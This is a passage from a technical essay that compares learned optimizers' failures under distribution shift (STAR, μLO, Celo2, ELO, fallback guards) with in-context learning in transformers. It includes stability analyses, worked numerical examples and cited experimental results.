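3. Success at recognition depends on whether the task, or its parts, appeared in training and whether the prompt identifies it clearly. Step sizes and diverging runs do not come into it.
4. The failures of learned optimizers therefore tell us little about how language models will behave on unfamiliar prompts, whether for better or worse.

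The first premise concerns optimizers and the second concerns language models. Either would weaken the analogy even if the other were false.

Work on long runs supports the weak-analogy view. One problem that *Narrowing the Focus* (2024) lists for learned optimizers is short-horizon bias, which arises from meta-training for a fixed number of steps and stops the optimizer from working over longer runs. Huang and colleagues, including Harrison, likewise blame meta-training that favours short runs. They moved compute from the parts of a run where it was wasted to the longer runs where optimizers fail, and used hand-designed optimizers as expert guides. This improved performance on both long runs and unfamiliar tasks, and took less than seven GPU-hours. However, someone who holds the breadth view could also claim this result, because run length is one way in which tasks vary.

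Blaine gives the clearest defense of the second premise in a forum post called *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, which replies to a paper by von Oswald and colleagues arguing that transformers learn from a prompt by gradient descent. Blaine's example is a prompt that gives the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for the capital of Germany. The model has already learned that the answer is Berlin, but without the examples it might reasonably continue with another geography question or a joke about geography. The examples indicate which kind of continuation the user wants, so Blaine calls the task "mostly one of problem identification and recall". In von Oswald and colleagues' regression problems, by contrast, the prompt contains the whole dataset and the task is never in doubt.

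Blaine concedes that a large model given an arbitrary list of number pairs might fit a rule to them on the spot, so the same model could both recognize some tasks and learn others. The capitals example shows that some prompts require no learning, but it cannot show how often this happens.

Recent work describes in-context learning in similar terms. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, it works when a model contains enough knowledge to generalize from the few examples in the prompt. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) treats it as selecting from the tasks a model learned in training. A model cannot directly select a task that was missing from training, but it may still perform one as a sequence of familiar subtasks, given a plan that divides the task up. On this account, a model that only recognizes familiar tasks could still perform some new ones, so a single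 success on a new task would not prove that it had learned a new rule.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The first is that, for a given task, some set of transformer weights would carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. The second is that ordinary training on text produces weights that do this for any well-defined task. The evidence for gradient descent came from hand-built weights and from transformers trained only on prompts of the tested kind, so it supports the first claim but leaves the second open.

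Proponents of the weak-analogy view also point to the effect of example order. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas a language model's answers can change when the examples are shuffled. In-context learning is therefore not equivalent to that form of gradient descent. But a procedure that took the examples one at a time could also depend on their order, and a model could learn from a prompt by some method other than gradient descent. The argument doesn't establish that the model only recognizes tasks, as the weak-analogy view claims.

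The dispute is partly about what counts as an optimizer. In the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the same work by von Oswald and colleagues, davidad describes the result as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replies that it is "vacuous" to call something an optimizer if it cannot adapt to a different objective. The transformers carried out a step that matches gradient descent on one particular loss and had no general method for reducing losses. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "optimizer", but a procedure for one fixed loss can still learn new rules from examples and can fail under distribution shift.

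The two training objectives are similar, but this doesn't settle how robust in-context learners are. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan et al., 2025) combines the objectives into one, in which the prediction for a new input x is f(x, g(D)). D is the data for one task, g turns it into a representation of that task, and f uses the representation to predict the answer. In a learned optimizer, training shapes g, which produces the weights of an ordinary network f. In an in-context learner, g passes the examples directly to f, and training shapes f. A learned optimizer can therefore fail only by producing bad weights, whereas an in-context learner can misread the examples, fit them badly or misapply what it has learned from them. This difference could as easily make in-context learners less robust as more robust.

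### Five tests

The five tests in the table could help separate the views. Rescaled inputs, such as numbers ten times larger than those in training, are a covariate shift. A longer context, with more examples than any training prompt had, is the nearest equivalent of running an optimizer past its horizon. A function of a new class, such as a sine wave for a model trained only on straight lines, is a task shift. The other two tests change how the model is made, one by training it on more varied tasks and the other by adding constraints to its architecture.

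The predictions are inferences from the three arguments, and some overlap. For instance, failure on rescaled inputs would support the structure view only if training had varied the scale widely, because otherwise the breadth view predicts the same failure. Testing on new classes of function would distinguish the views more clearly, especially if researchers track the error as they add examples. Architectural constraints are useful because researchers can change them without changing the training data.

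The last column gives predictions only for language models trained on text, because the weak-analogy view is about those models. Its defenders can therefore accept that a small transformer trained only on regression prompts will fail just as a learned optimizer does.

| Test | Structure view | Breadth view | Weak-analogy view (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled inputs | Errors grow quickly outside the training range unless the architecture corrects for scale | Errors stay small if training covered many scales | Little change as long as the model still recognizes the task |
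| Contexts longer than in training | Predictions get worse past the training length, as with optimizers run past their horizon | Predictions hold up or improve if training covered many lengths | Extra examples stop helping once the task is clear, and errors do not compound as they do in optimizers |
| Functions of a new class | The model fails, and more examples do not rescue it | The error keeps falling as examples are added, perhaps slowly | The model falls back on the nearest familiar task or combines familiar parts |
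| More task diversity | The range of success widens, but failures return outside it | Beyond some level of diversity, the model also learns tasks unlike any in training | The model recognizes more tasks but does not become a general learner |
| Architectural constraints | Robustness improves greatly with the same training data | Constraints help when tasks are few and matter less as variety grows | Constraints that stabilize optimizers make little difference |

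## Do the failures come from unstable repeated updates?

If a learned optimizer enlarges some error slightly at every step, the error grows exponentially, and a training run can look normal for a long time before it diverges. The weak-analogy view relies on this explanation. The explanation also suggests fixes, and researchers have tried several since 2020. Their results are the best available evidence about what causes the failures.

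### How an error grows

Harrison and colleagues study a very simple case, a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point is at zero:

L(φ) = ½ φᵀHφ

The matrix H contains the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes along each direction. The gradient here is Hφ. The update has two parts: ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size α, and a learned matrix P that also multiplies the gradient. P is a preconditioner, meaning that it can take larger steps in some directions than in others. Together they give

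φ(t+1) = φ(t) − (αI + P)Hφ(t) = Aφ(t), with A = I − (αI + P)H

where I is the identity matrix. Because the lowest point is at zero, φ(t) is also the remaining error. Every step multiplies it by A, so after t steps it equals Aᵗφ(0). In the full version of the model, the lowest point also jumps about at random from step to step, to imitate the noise of training on small batches. The noise keeps adding new errors but leaves A unchanged.

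Each eigenvalue of A is the factor by which A multiplies the error along one direction. Errors shrink to zero over repeated updates if all the eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1. If any eigenvalue is below −1 or above 1, the error along its direction grows without limit, even if errors in every other direction shrink.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives conditions on P that prevent this growth. It assumes that H is symmetric with positive eigenvalues (so the bowl curves upwards in every direction), that α is not negative, and that P is diagonalizable with real eigenvalues. No eigenvalue of A is then larger than 1 in size if

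λ_min(P) ≥ −α

λ_max(P) ≤ 2/λ_max(H) − α

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The lower bound rules out climbing. Below it, the learned part pushes uphill in some direction more strongly than the built-in gradient descent pulls downhill. The upper bound rules out overshooting. Above it, a step along a steep direction can cross the bowl and land farther from the bottom than it started. Exactly at a bound, an error may neither shrink nor grow, so guaranteed convergence needs both inequalities to be strict.

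The proof assumes slightly more than the theorem states. It treats αI + P as positive semidefinite, which real eigenvalues alone do not guarantee, so in effect P has to be symmetric, as preconditioners commonly are. A more serious limitation is that P is a fixed matrix, whereas a real learned optimizer is nonlinear, keeps running averages, and works on a loss whose curvature changes during training. The theorem shows how a run can go wrong, but we can't use it to predict when an optimizer such as VeLO will diverge.

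### Why short runs hide the fault

In one dimension with α = 0, meta-training on bowls of curvature 10 might settle on a learned step of P = 0.15. Each update then multiplies the error by 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5, so the optimizer lands on the opposite side of the bowl at half the distance from the minimum. After 20 updates, the error is about a millionth of its initial size.

The same step size is stable only up to a curvature of 2/0.15, or about 13.3. On a new bowl of curvature 13.4, the factor is 1 − 0.15 × 13.4 = −1.01, so the error grows by 1% per step. An error that starts at one millionth is about 2.7 millionths after 100 steps and 0.02 after 1,000. It passes 1 at around step 1,390 and is about 440 after 2,000 steps. The loss, which depends on the square of the error, rises from about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ at step 100 to about 1.3 million at step 2,000.

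If meta-training had included this second bowl but stopped each run at 100 steps, the growing error would have added almost nothing to the average loss, so it would not have pushed meta-training toward a smaller step. This depends on the error starting out tiny. An error of 1 would have grown to 2.7 within 100 steps, which is easy to notice. But a real network has so many directions that some will start close to their best values.

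The new bowl is only 34% steeper than the old one. In Lv and colleagues' example, a bowl three times too steep doubles the error at every step, so the run fails almost immediately. Slight mismatches take much longer to show. Harrison and colleagues note that real neural networks tend to train close to the upper bound, so slight mismatches are likely in practice.

Longer meta-training runs would expose the fault, but the runs that expose it most clearly also produce the noisiest gradients. In the quadratic model, the repeated multiplication by A that makes the error grow also makes the meta-training gradient large and noisy, as in Metz and colleagues' 2019 example with a single learning rate.

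Huang and colleagues write the accumulation of errors in a more general form:

θ(m) − θ*(m) ≈ Σ_{n=0…m−1} C(n,m) ε(n)

Here θ(m) stands for the weights at step m of the model being trained, θ*(m) for their ideal values, and ε(n) for the optimizer's mistake at step n. C(n,m) describes how that mistake carries forward to step m. In the quadratic example, C(n,m) is a power of A. A mistake made 20 steps ago hardly matters with a factor of −0.5, but with a factor of −1.01 every old mistake is still growing.

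### Longer runs on a familiar task

A real optimizer shows the same delay. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, meta-trained an optimizer designed by Andrychowicz and colleagues on the same handwritten-digits task, again in runs of 100 steps. They then tested it on the same network and dataset for much longer. At first it reduced the loss faster than plain gradient descent, but after around 1,000 steps the loss began to rise.

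Only the length of the run had changed, so unfamiliar data or an unfamiliar architecture can't explain this failure. But the result doesn't show that a factor slightly above 1 caused it. Late in a run, the weights and gradients may be unlike any in the first 100 steps, so the optimizer may also have responded badly to unfamiliar inputs. A better way to separate these explanations is to change the optimizer's design while keeping its meta-training tasks the same.

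### STAR: a built-in downhill step

Harrison and colleagues used their analysis to redesign the 197-parameter optimizer that Celo2 also builds on. Their version, STAR ("stabilized through ample regularization"), differs from the original in three main ways.

They added to each update a step computed by two hand-designed optimizers, Adam and AggMo (which combines several running averages of the gradient). The learned network can change the size of this step but not its direction, so part of every update should point roughly downhill. They also applied weight decay to the learned network during meta-training, which keeps its weights small and limits its output, and they divided that output by a running average of the gradient's size.

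The built-in step isn't enough by itself to keep the updates stable, as the worked example shows. If the learned part points uphill, with P = −0.02, the error on a bowl of curvature 10 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. Adding a built-in step of α = 0.05 brings the factor down to 0.7. But if the learned part already overshoots, adding the same step increases the overshoot. With P = 0.15, the factor on the same bowl goes from −0.5 to −1, and the error never shrinks.

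Weight decay and the division deal with overshooting. Ideally, the division multiplies the update by the inverse square root of H. The factor in the example then becomes 1 − 0.15√H, which is 0.53 at curvature 10 and 0.45 at curvature 13.4. The same learned step stays stable up to a curvature of about 178 instead of 13.3. A running average of gradient sizes can only approximate this, but it makes the optimizer depend less on how steep the task is.

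Harrison and colleagues meta-trained STAR on a single task, training a small network to classify images of clothing, in runs of 2,000 steps. The original optimizer, meta-trained on the same task, diverged when runs went past that length, while STAR continued to do well for almost 100 times as many steps. They also tried both optimizers on very different tasks, including a recurrent language model and a transformer with 175 times as many parameters as the clothing network. The original diverged in all four cases they highlight, while STAR kept reducing the loss and often did about as well as Adam with a tuned learning rate.

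That last result holds only with the right amount of weight decay, which varied between tasks, so STAR's performance on unfamiliar problems still depends on this setting. Even so, the comparison is unusually clean because the meta-training task was the same. A few changes to the design turned divergence into steady progress, as the structure view predicts.

### μLO: correcting for width

For width, the cause is easy to calculate. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Suppose those outputs have size 1 and an optimizer changes every incoming weight by 0.001, with each change matching the sign of its input. The sum then shifts by about 1 if the unit has 1,024 inputs and by about 8 if it has 8,192, so weight changes that are harmless in a narrow network can be far too large in a wide one.

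Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024; published at ICLR 2026), in *μLO*, dealt with this by dividing the learned update for each hidden layer by the layer's number of inputs. They also rescaled the starting weights and the output layer to match. These rules come from the maximal update parametrization, an existing method that lets engineers tune Adam on a small network and reuse the settings on a wider one. They prove that the rules also apply to VeLO's design and to the smaller design behind STAR. The proof assumes that weights and inputs become aligned during training, as they are in the example above.

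They then meta-trained learned optimizers with and without the rules, using the same tasks and compute. The tasks were 1,000-step training runs of image classifiers with layers of 128, 512 or 1,024 units. Without the rules, the smaller optimizer diverged on networks wider than 2,048 units. On larger images it diverged at a width of 512, even though meta-training had included that width. With the rules, its loss kept improving as the networks became wider.

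This is evidence against a simple form of the breadth view, in which varying the width in meta-training is enough for an optimizer to handle wider networks. Three widths is not much variety, though, and variety did help among optimizers that used the rules. One meta-trained on all three widths did better on wide networks than one meta-trained only on a width of 128.

The rules also helped in ways that the theory doesn't cover. Thérien and colleagues ran their optimizers for 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training length, and the loss fell steadily on all three test networks. The versions without the rules failed to reduce the loss on one network, became unstable on another, and diverged after about 8,000 steps on the third. The rules also stabilized training on 16-layer networks, although the networks in meta-training had only three layers. Thérien and colleagues suspect that steadier activations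 explain both results.

Adam has the same problem with width, so the failure doesn't come from the update rule being learned. When Thérien and colleagues used Adam on wide networks without the scaling rules, the activations blew up even sooner than with the learned optimizers. People who use Adam usually avoid this by choosing a smaller learning rate, but that isn't possible with a learned optimizer that has no adjustable step size.

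### Celo and Celo2: giving the step size back to the user

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, tried to improve generalization with only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. Their optimizer, Celo, uses one small network to compute the update for each weight and another, the scheduler, to scale all the updates up or down as training proceeds. They meta-trained the first network, froze it, and then meta-trained the scheduler.

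Celo's designers scored each optimizer by dividing the best tuned Adam run's final loss by the optimizer's own, so a score above 1 beats Adam. On 17 unfamiliar tasks, Celo averaged 1.20 after the highest and lowest quarters of the scores were left out. When both parts were trained together, Celo quickly overfitted to the meta-training tasks and averaged only 0.89. The 17 tests lasted 2,000 steps, the longest run in Celo's meta-training, so they did not test how it performs on longer runs. Celo later failed to generalize to large models, which its designers attributed to the learned scheduler.

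For Celo2, released in February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues dropped the scheduler. The user chooses a learning rate η and a schedule for it, as with Adam. They also normalized the update for each block of weights. If Δ is the output of the learned network for one block, the basic version of the optimizer applies

p(t+1) = p(t) − η Δ / ‖Δ‖_rms

where p stands for the weights in the block and ‖Δ‖_rms is the root mean square of Δ, a measure of its typical size. (The formula leaves out optional weight decay.) The learned network now controls only the direction of the update. However large its raw output, the typical change per weight is η.

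Normalization prevents the exponential growth in the worked example, though it can't correct a bad direction. With η = 0.001, the typical weight can move by at most 2 over 2,000 steps, because the movement adds up instead of compounding. A factor of −1.01 would have multiplied the error by about 440 million in the same number of steps. But normalized steps don't shrink near the bottom of the bowl, so the weights will bounce around there unless the user lowers η. In the tests, η rose briefly at the start and then declined to zero.

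After only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training on tiny images, Celo2 was stable on the 1.3-billion-parameter language model and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned version of Adam. On an ImageNet vision transformer, it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included vision transformers and ImageNet and Celo2's had included neither.

Part of this success comes from hand-designed components. The full version of Celo2 uses Adam for biases and other one-dimensional weights. For weight matrices, it uses a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, that makes each update roughly equal in size in all directions. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, Muon's final validation loss was 3.356 and Celo2's was 3.368. When Moudgil and colleagues also added one of Muon's scaling constants, Celo2 matched Muon almost exactly. That version differed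 from Muon only in using a learned update instead of a running average of gradients, so the learned part added very little on this task.

The stability doesn't depend on those components, though. A basic version without Adam or the step from Muon was also stable on GPT-2, if less effective. Moudgil and colleagues tested its ingredients separately on a 30-million-parameter language model, tuning the learning rate each time:

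| Version of Celo2's basic optimizer | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.812 |
| Network also controls the size of the step for each weight, before normalization | 3.900 |
| No normalization | 3.961 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| No random rescaling of weights in meta-training | 4.417 |

Normalization helped when it was present during meta-training but made the result slightly worse when added afterwards. Random rescaling of the weights, which adds variety to the training tasks, had the largest effect. The benefit of normalization is consistent with the structure view, but the larger effect of rescaling in this test supports the breadth view.

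The gradient-blending optimizer of Choi and colleagues is more restrictive in one respect and less in another. Each average of past gradients gets a nonnegative share of the update, and the shares add up to one. The network can't reverse a gradient, though it still sets the overall size of the step. An old gradient may point uphill by the time the optimizer uses it, so the design doesn't guarantee descent. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours. In the 100,000-step test, Adam trained the model's input and output layers, and the competing optimizers had default settings, so the learned optimizer's lead over them may be weak evidence of its quality. Its stability over such a long run is more impressive.

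### ELO: practising the late stages of training

Huang and colleagues changed the optimizer's meta-training but not its design. Ordinary meta-training repeats the early steps every time it restarts from random weights. Their method, ELO (July 2026), moves compute away from those steps.

After each meta-training run, ELO finds the step at which the loss was lowest, before it levelled off or rose, and saves the complete training state from that step. Later runs start from a saved state 80% of the time, instead of from random weights. A restarted run can then produce a saved state from an even later step. In a test with a restart rate of 90%, this process reached step 91,221, although no single run lasted more than about 2,000 steps.

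Restarts alone made meta-training unstable. The optimizer faced the hardest part of a run before it had learned reliable updates, and the meta-training gradients became large and noisy, much as the quadratic model predicts. To prevent this, the optimizer first learns to imitate a hand-designed expert. At the start, the expert makes every update, and the loss measures how far the learned optimizer's update differs from the expert's in direction and size. The learned optimizer gradually takes over the updates, and the goal changes from imitation to reducing the task loss, so it can eventually outperform the expert.

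ELO most improved a plain learned optimizer that had neither a normalized output nor a built-in downhill step. After ordinary meta-training, this optimizer trained an ImageNet vision transformer to only 32% accuracy. With ELO, the same design trained it to 75%, slightly above tuned Adam's 74%. On ResNet-50, another image classifier, ELO raised accuracy from 65% to 74%, still below Adam's 76%.

ELO applied to Celo2 gave the lowest validation loss of any optimizer tested on GPT-2 models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, beating both Muon and Adam. Muon did better on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They expect that larger-scale meta-training and width corrections like those in μLO would help.

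ELO counts against a strict version of the structure view, since the plain optimizer became much more robust without any change to its design. But the optimizer learned from Adam at the start, so its training still gave it hand-designed knowledge. Huang and colleagues also found that imitation without restarts greatly improved performance on a language model, and that adding restarts gave a further gain, which grew later in the run. Training on long runs therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

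### Falling back on a hand-designed rule

Another approach is to let the learned optimizer propose a step and check the proposal before using it. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (2020) describes an early version, which applies one step of a trusted method to the learned optimizer's proposed weights. If that step would move the weights less than a threshold based on earlier progress, the program accepts the proposal. Otherwise it uses the trusted method's own step.

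Vítků and colleagues use a simpler check. Their program computes a learned update and an ordinary gradient step from the current weights, then keeps whichever gives the lower loss. They prove that this converges to the minimum if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (a bowl that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction) and the gradient steps have a suitable size. For other losses, they claim convergence only to a local minimum. The guarantee holds for any learned optimizer because the program can always fall back on the gradient step.

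Comparing single steps didn't work, because the learned optimizer usually raised the loss considerably before lowering it, and Vítků and colleagues found that it needed this phase. They therefore let each method take ten steps and compared the average loss on ten new batches of data. On the digits task, the guarded optimizer was as fast as the learned one at the start and switched to gradient descent when the learned one began to diverge. The 2020 method also prevented divergence but lost much of the early speed.

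The guard failed on an unfamiliar dataset, where the guarded optimizer started to diverge after about 20,000 steps. Vítků and colleagues suspect that the loss had become so low that random differences between batches were larger than the difference between the two methods, so the program too often picked the wrong one. Their proof assumes that the losses are compared accurately, and ten batches were no longer enough for that.

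Fallback rules reassure people who want to use a learned optimizer, but they don't make the learned part more general. They also need a reliable loss, which a prompt doesn't provide. A language model could test its inferred rule on examples held back from the prompt, but with so few examples the comparison would be even noisier than the one that failed here.

### What the repairs mean for the three views

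Unstable updates are a good explanation for divergence, especially when it begins late in a run or on wider networks, but they don't explain every failure. VeLO's trouble with resumed runs came mostly from a step count that never occurred in meta-training. Instability doesn't explain Muon's lead over ELO at 1.3 billion parameters either. A stable optimizer can still produce mediocre update directions, and Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out.

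The best support for the structure view comes from STAR and μLO, where researchers changed the design but kept the tasks fixed. But the view's claim that training does nothing to favour robust algorithms is too strong. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* describes optimizers that learned momentum, learning-rate schedules and gradient clipping through training alone. Clipping limits the effect of unusually large gradients, a safeguard of the kind designers add by hand. Training can evidently find such safeguards when they improve results on the training tasks. It does little to correct faults like the 1% growth per step, because they hardly affect those results.

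The ELO results and the random rescaling in Celo2 support the breadth view, but the variety that helped was closely matched to the faults. Rescaling the weights exposed the optimizer to different gradient sizes, and restarts exposed it to late stages of training. VeLO had far more variety in its meta-training, but it did worse than Celo2 on large language models.

The best evidence for the weak-analogy view is that the repairs were specific and took little compute. They included dividing by the number of inputs, normalizing the output and starting some runs from a later point, and the later methods took between one and about 100 GPU-hours to meta-train. If learned algorithms were fragile in some general way, such small changes should not have worked so well. Most of the repairs also concern step sizes and run lengths, which have no obvious counterpart when a language model reads a prompt,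 although a similar multiplying factor can appear inside a transformer's attention layers.

But the repairs were easy only because researchers could see what was wrong. They had the update rule written out as a formula, could work out how it should change with network width, and could watch the loss at every step. Nobody can yet do the same for whatever learning algorithm a large language model runs on a prompt, so a fault there might be just as simple but much harder to find.

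## Do small transformers fail in the same way?

The simplest ones do, for nearly the same reason. A transformer with one simplified layer, trained on regression prompts, learns to take a single gradient step whose size suits its training inputs. On larger inputs it overshoots, as a learned optimizer does on a steeper loss function. Deeper and more realistic transformers are less affected, but they also become less accurate when the inputs change scale.

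### Gradient steps inside a transformer

An attention layer compares the query with each example in the prompt, then adds up the examples' contents with weights that depend on the comparison. In an ordinary transformer, an operation called softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves softmax out and uses the raw comparisons as weights, which makes the layer much easier to analyse.

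von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a linear-attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i), and we want to fit a linear rule y = wᵀx by reducing the average squared error. Starting from w = 0, one gradient step of size η gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for a new input x_q is then

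w₁ᵀx_q = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_iᵀx_q)

Each known answer y_i counts in proportion to how well its input matches the query. Linear attention computes this kind of sum, and von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make the two sums identical.

To see whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random linear rules, with ten examples per prompt. The trained weights matched the constructed ones, apart from a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no other weights give such a layer a lower training loss on linear regression data.

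The evidence is weaker for deeper models. A transformer that applied one trained layer twice did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. Its behaviour and weights matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, which evens out the curvature. With five separately trained layers, the variant still closely matched the transformer's predictions after the researchers tuned its settings for each layer. But averaging the two models' weights now raised the loss, so they matched only in behaviour.

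In their 2023 experiments on next-step prediction, von Oswald and colleagues used synthetic sequences instead of pairs. For sequences, the gradient-descent construction needs each position to hold both the current and previous observations, which the raw input does not provide. After training, a linear readout could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, even in seven-layer transformers with softmax. Training had therefore produced the preparatory step that the construction requires. This supports the gradient-descent account but doesn't show what the later layers do with the result.

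### Why doubling the inputs quadruples the answer

Zhang and colleagues worked out what a single linear-attention layer learns when its training inputs have covariance Λ. This matrix records how widely the inputs vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. They proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a suitable starting point, reaches the lowest possible training loss. If the training prompts are long, the trained layer's prediction is approximately

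ŷ = x_qᵀ Λ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ y_i x_i

where M is the number of examples in the new prompt. This is again one gradient step from zero, with Λ⁻¹ as the preconditioner. The layer acquires Λ⁻¹ during training and keeps it in its weights.

When the answers follow a linear rule, y_i = wᵀx_i, the average of y_i x_i in a long prompt is close to Λw. The stored Λ⁻¹ cancels the Λ, leaving ŷ ≈ wᵀx_q, the right answer. The cancellation doesn't depend on w, so the layer can handle rules with far larger weights than any in training. Random noise in the answers also averages out. If the rule is not linear, the layer comes close to the best linear fit.

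Now multiply all the inputs by c. The answers grow by c too, so the average of y_i x_i grows by c² and becomes c²Λw. The weights still contain the old Λ⁻¹, which gives

ŷ ≈ x_qᵀ Λ⁻¹ c²Λw = c² wᵀx_q

The prediction is wrong by a factor of c², so doubling the inputs makes the answer four times too large.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose the training inputs have a variance of 1 and the rule is y = 3x. In a prompt with inputs of 1 and −1, the answers are 3 and −3, and the average of y·x is 3, the correct slope. With inputs of 2 and −2, the answers are 6 and −6, and the average is 12. The layer then uses a slope of 12 and predicts 24 for an input of 2, when the right answer is 6. Least squares divides the 12 by the average of x² in the prompt, which is now 4, and gets 3. The trained layer doesn't adjust for the scale of the inputs in each prompt, so its slope is correct only when that scale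 matches the training data.

Scaling the inputs by c multiplies the curvature of the prompt's squared error by c², so a step that was exactly right in training now multiplies the error by 1 − c². Once c exceeds √2, about 1.41, this factor is below −1, and the layer does worse than if it always answered zero. The same upper bound on step size separates stable from unstable learned optimizers. Adding more examples to the prompt doesn't help, because it makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the factor c².

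The layer also depends on the length of its training prompts. In the exact formula, the matrix Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N)I replaces Λ, where N is the number of examples in a training prompt and tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances. This shrinks every prediction, which is sensible when a short prompt gives only a rough estimate of the rule, but the shrinkage stays the same when a new prompt is longer. For 20-dimensional inputs of unit variance and 40-example training prompts, the prediction approaches only about 66% of the right answer as the new prompt gets longer.

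Zhang and colleagues proved that training on varied inputs doesn't fix the problem with scale, at least for this architecture. They gave each training prompt its own random covariance, and the layer again reached the lowest possible loss. But it can store only one matrix, which has to be a compromise across prompts. When the variances follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and the prompts are long, its predictions average one third of the right answer. More varied training can't help because the layer can't compute the inverse covariance from the prompt, so the structure view is correct here. A larger network might be able to compute the inverse.

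### Larger transformers on the same task

Garg and colleagues tested this before the theory existed. They took their 12-layer transformer for linear rules and scaled either the rule's weights or the inputs, with 40 examples in each prompt:

| Scaling factor | Error with scaled rule weights | Error with scaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
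| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

As the theory predicts, new rules do little harm and rescaled inputs do a lot, but the errors are far smaller than a single linear-attention layer would make. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, such a layer trained on the same prompts would have an error of about 0.34 even at the normal scale. With doubled inputs, its squared error would be more than six times that of always answering zero. So the 12-layer transformer is clearly doing something better than taking one step of fixed size.

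The transformer handled several other shifts well. When noise was added to the answers, its error closely followed that of least squares, including the jump when the number of examples is near the number of dimensions. When the examples all lay in one region of the input space and the query in another, its error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004. It did less well when inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. It matched least squares for the first ten examples, but then its error levelled off while least squares kept improving. Larger models usually did better on the harder shifts, even when they had gained little on ordinary prompts.

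Garg and colleagues also tested a transformer on linear rules after training it only on prompts generated by small neural networks. Its error fell from 0.34 with 20 examples to 0.01 with 100, so it was learning from the examples. But this was a fairly easy test, because a network of that kind can represent a linear rule exactly, which makes linear rules a special case of the training task.

Zhang and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style transformers on linear rules, some with one fixed covariance and some with a new random covariance for each prompt. The models trained on a fixed covariance did well on random covariances of ordinary size but failed when the inputs were two or three times larger. Training on random covariances improved the results on larger inputs, but the models still did worse than least squares when the inputs were three times larger. Varying the covariance therefore helped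 these models in a way that it could not help the single layer, but it did not give them a method that works at every scale.

Error also rose sharply in all of their models when a prompt contained more examples than the training prompts did. Zhang and colleagues suspect the positional encodings, the learned numbers that mark each position in the prompt. Training never adjusts the encodings for positions it doesn't reach, so they keep their random starting values. If that is right, the failure closely resembles VeLO's trouble with unfamiliar step counts in resumed runs. Zhang and colleagues also mention another group's finding that removing the encodings improves results on longer prompts. So this failure probably comes from one unfamiliar input rather than from compounding errors.

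### Errors that grow from layer to layer

But errors can compound across layers if each layer takes its own gradient step. The following example, which repeats the one-layer calculation, does not appear in any of these papers.

Suppose each of twelve linear-attention layers takes a step of size 0.5 on inputs of unit variance, so that the curvature is 1. Each layer then halves the error, and 1/4,096 of the original error remains after all twelve. If the inputs are 2.2 times larger, the curvature is 2.2² = 4.84. Each layer now multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 4.84 = −1.42, and after twelve layers the error is about 67 times its original size.

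The twelve small steps are stable up to a scaling of 2, while one full step is stable only up to √2. But a single full step at a scaling of 2.2 enlarges the error less than fourfold. Smaller steps widen the safe range, but more layers make the failure outside it worse. In this example, twelve layers are enough for errors to compound, whereas the weak-analogy view depends on transformers having too few layers for that to happen.

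von Oswald and colleagues saw something similar in a trained model. They took the single layer that they had trained to make one update and applied it repeatedly. The loss soon diverged, and so did the loss of ordinary gradient descent with a step size tuned for one step. When they multiplied both updates by 0.75, both kept reducing the loss for 50 steps. This is a small version of a learned optimizer running past its horizon, and shrinking the step fixed it. For models with more than two layers, they also clipped every activation to between −10 and 10 after each layer to make training more stable. On larger inputs, the clipping kept the loss from rising beyond a certain level.

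### Depth and shared weights

A deep transformer can take a different step in each layer, which can help it handle a wider range of inputs. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) calculated how many layers this takes. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature that a prompt may have. The number of layers has to grow in proportion to √κ if each layer can take only a preconditioned gradient step, but only in proportion to log κ if the layers can also transform the inputs. Raising κ from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first requirement by ten but only doubles the second. Known constructions achieve both depths, up to a constant factor.

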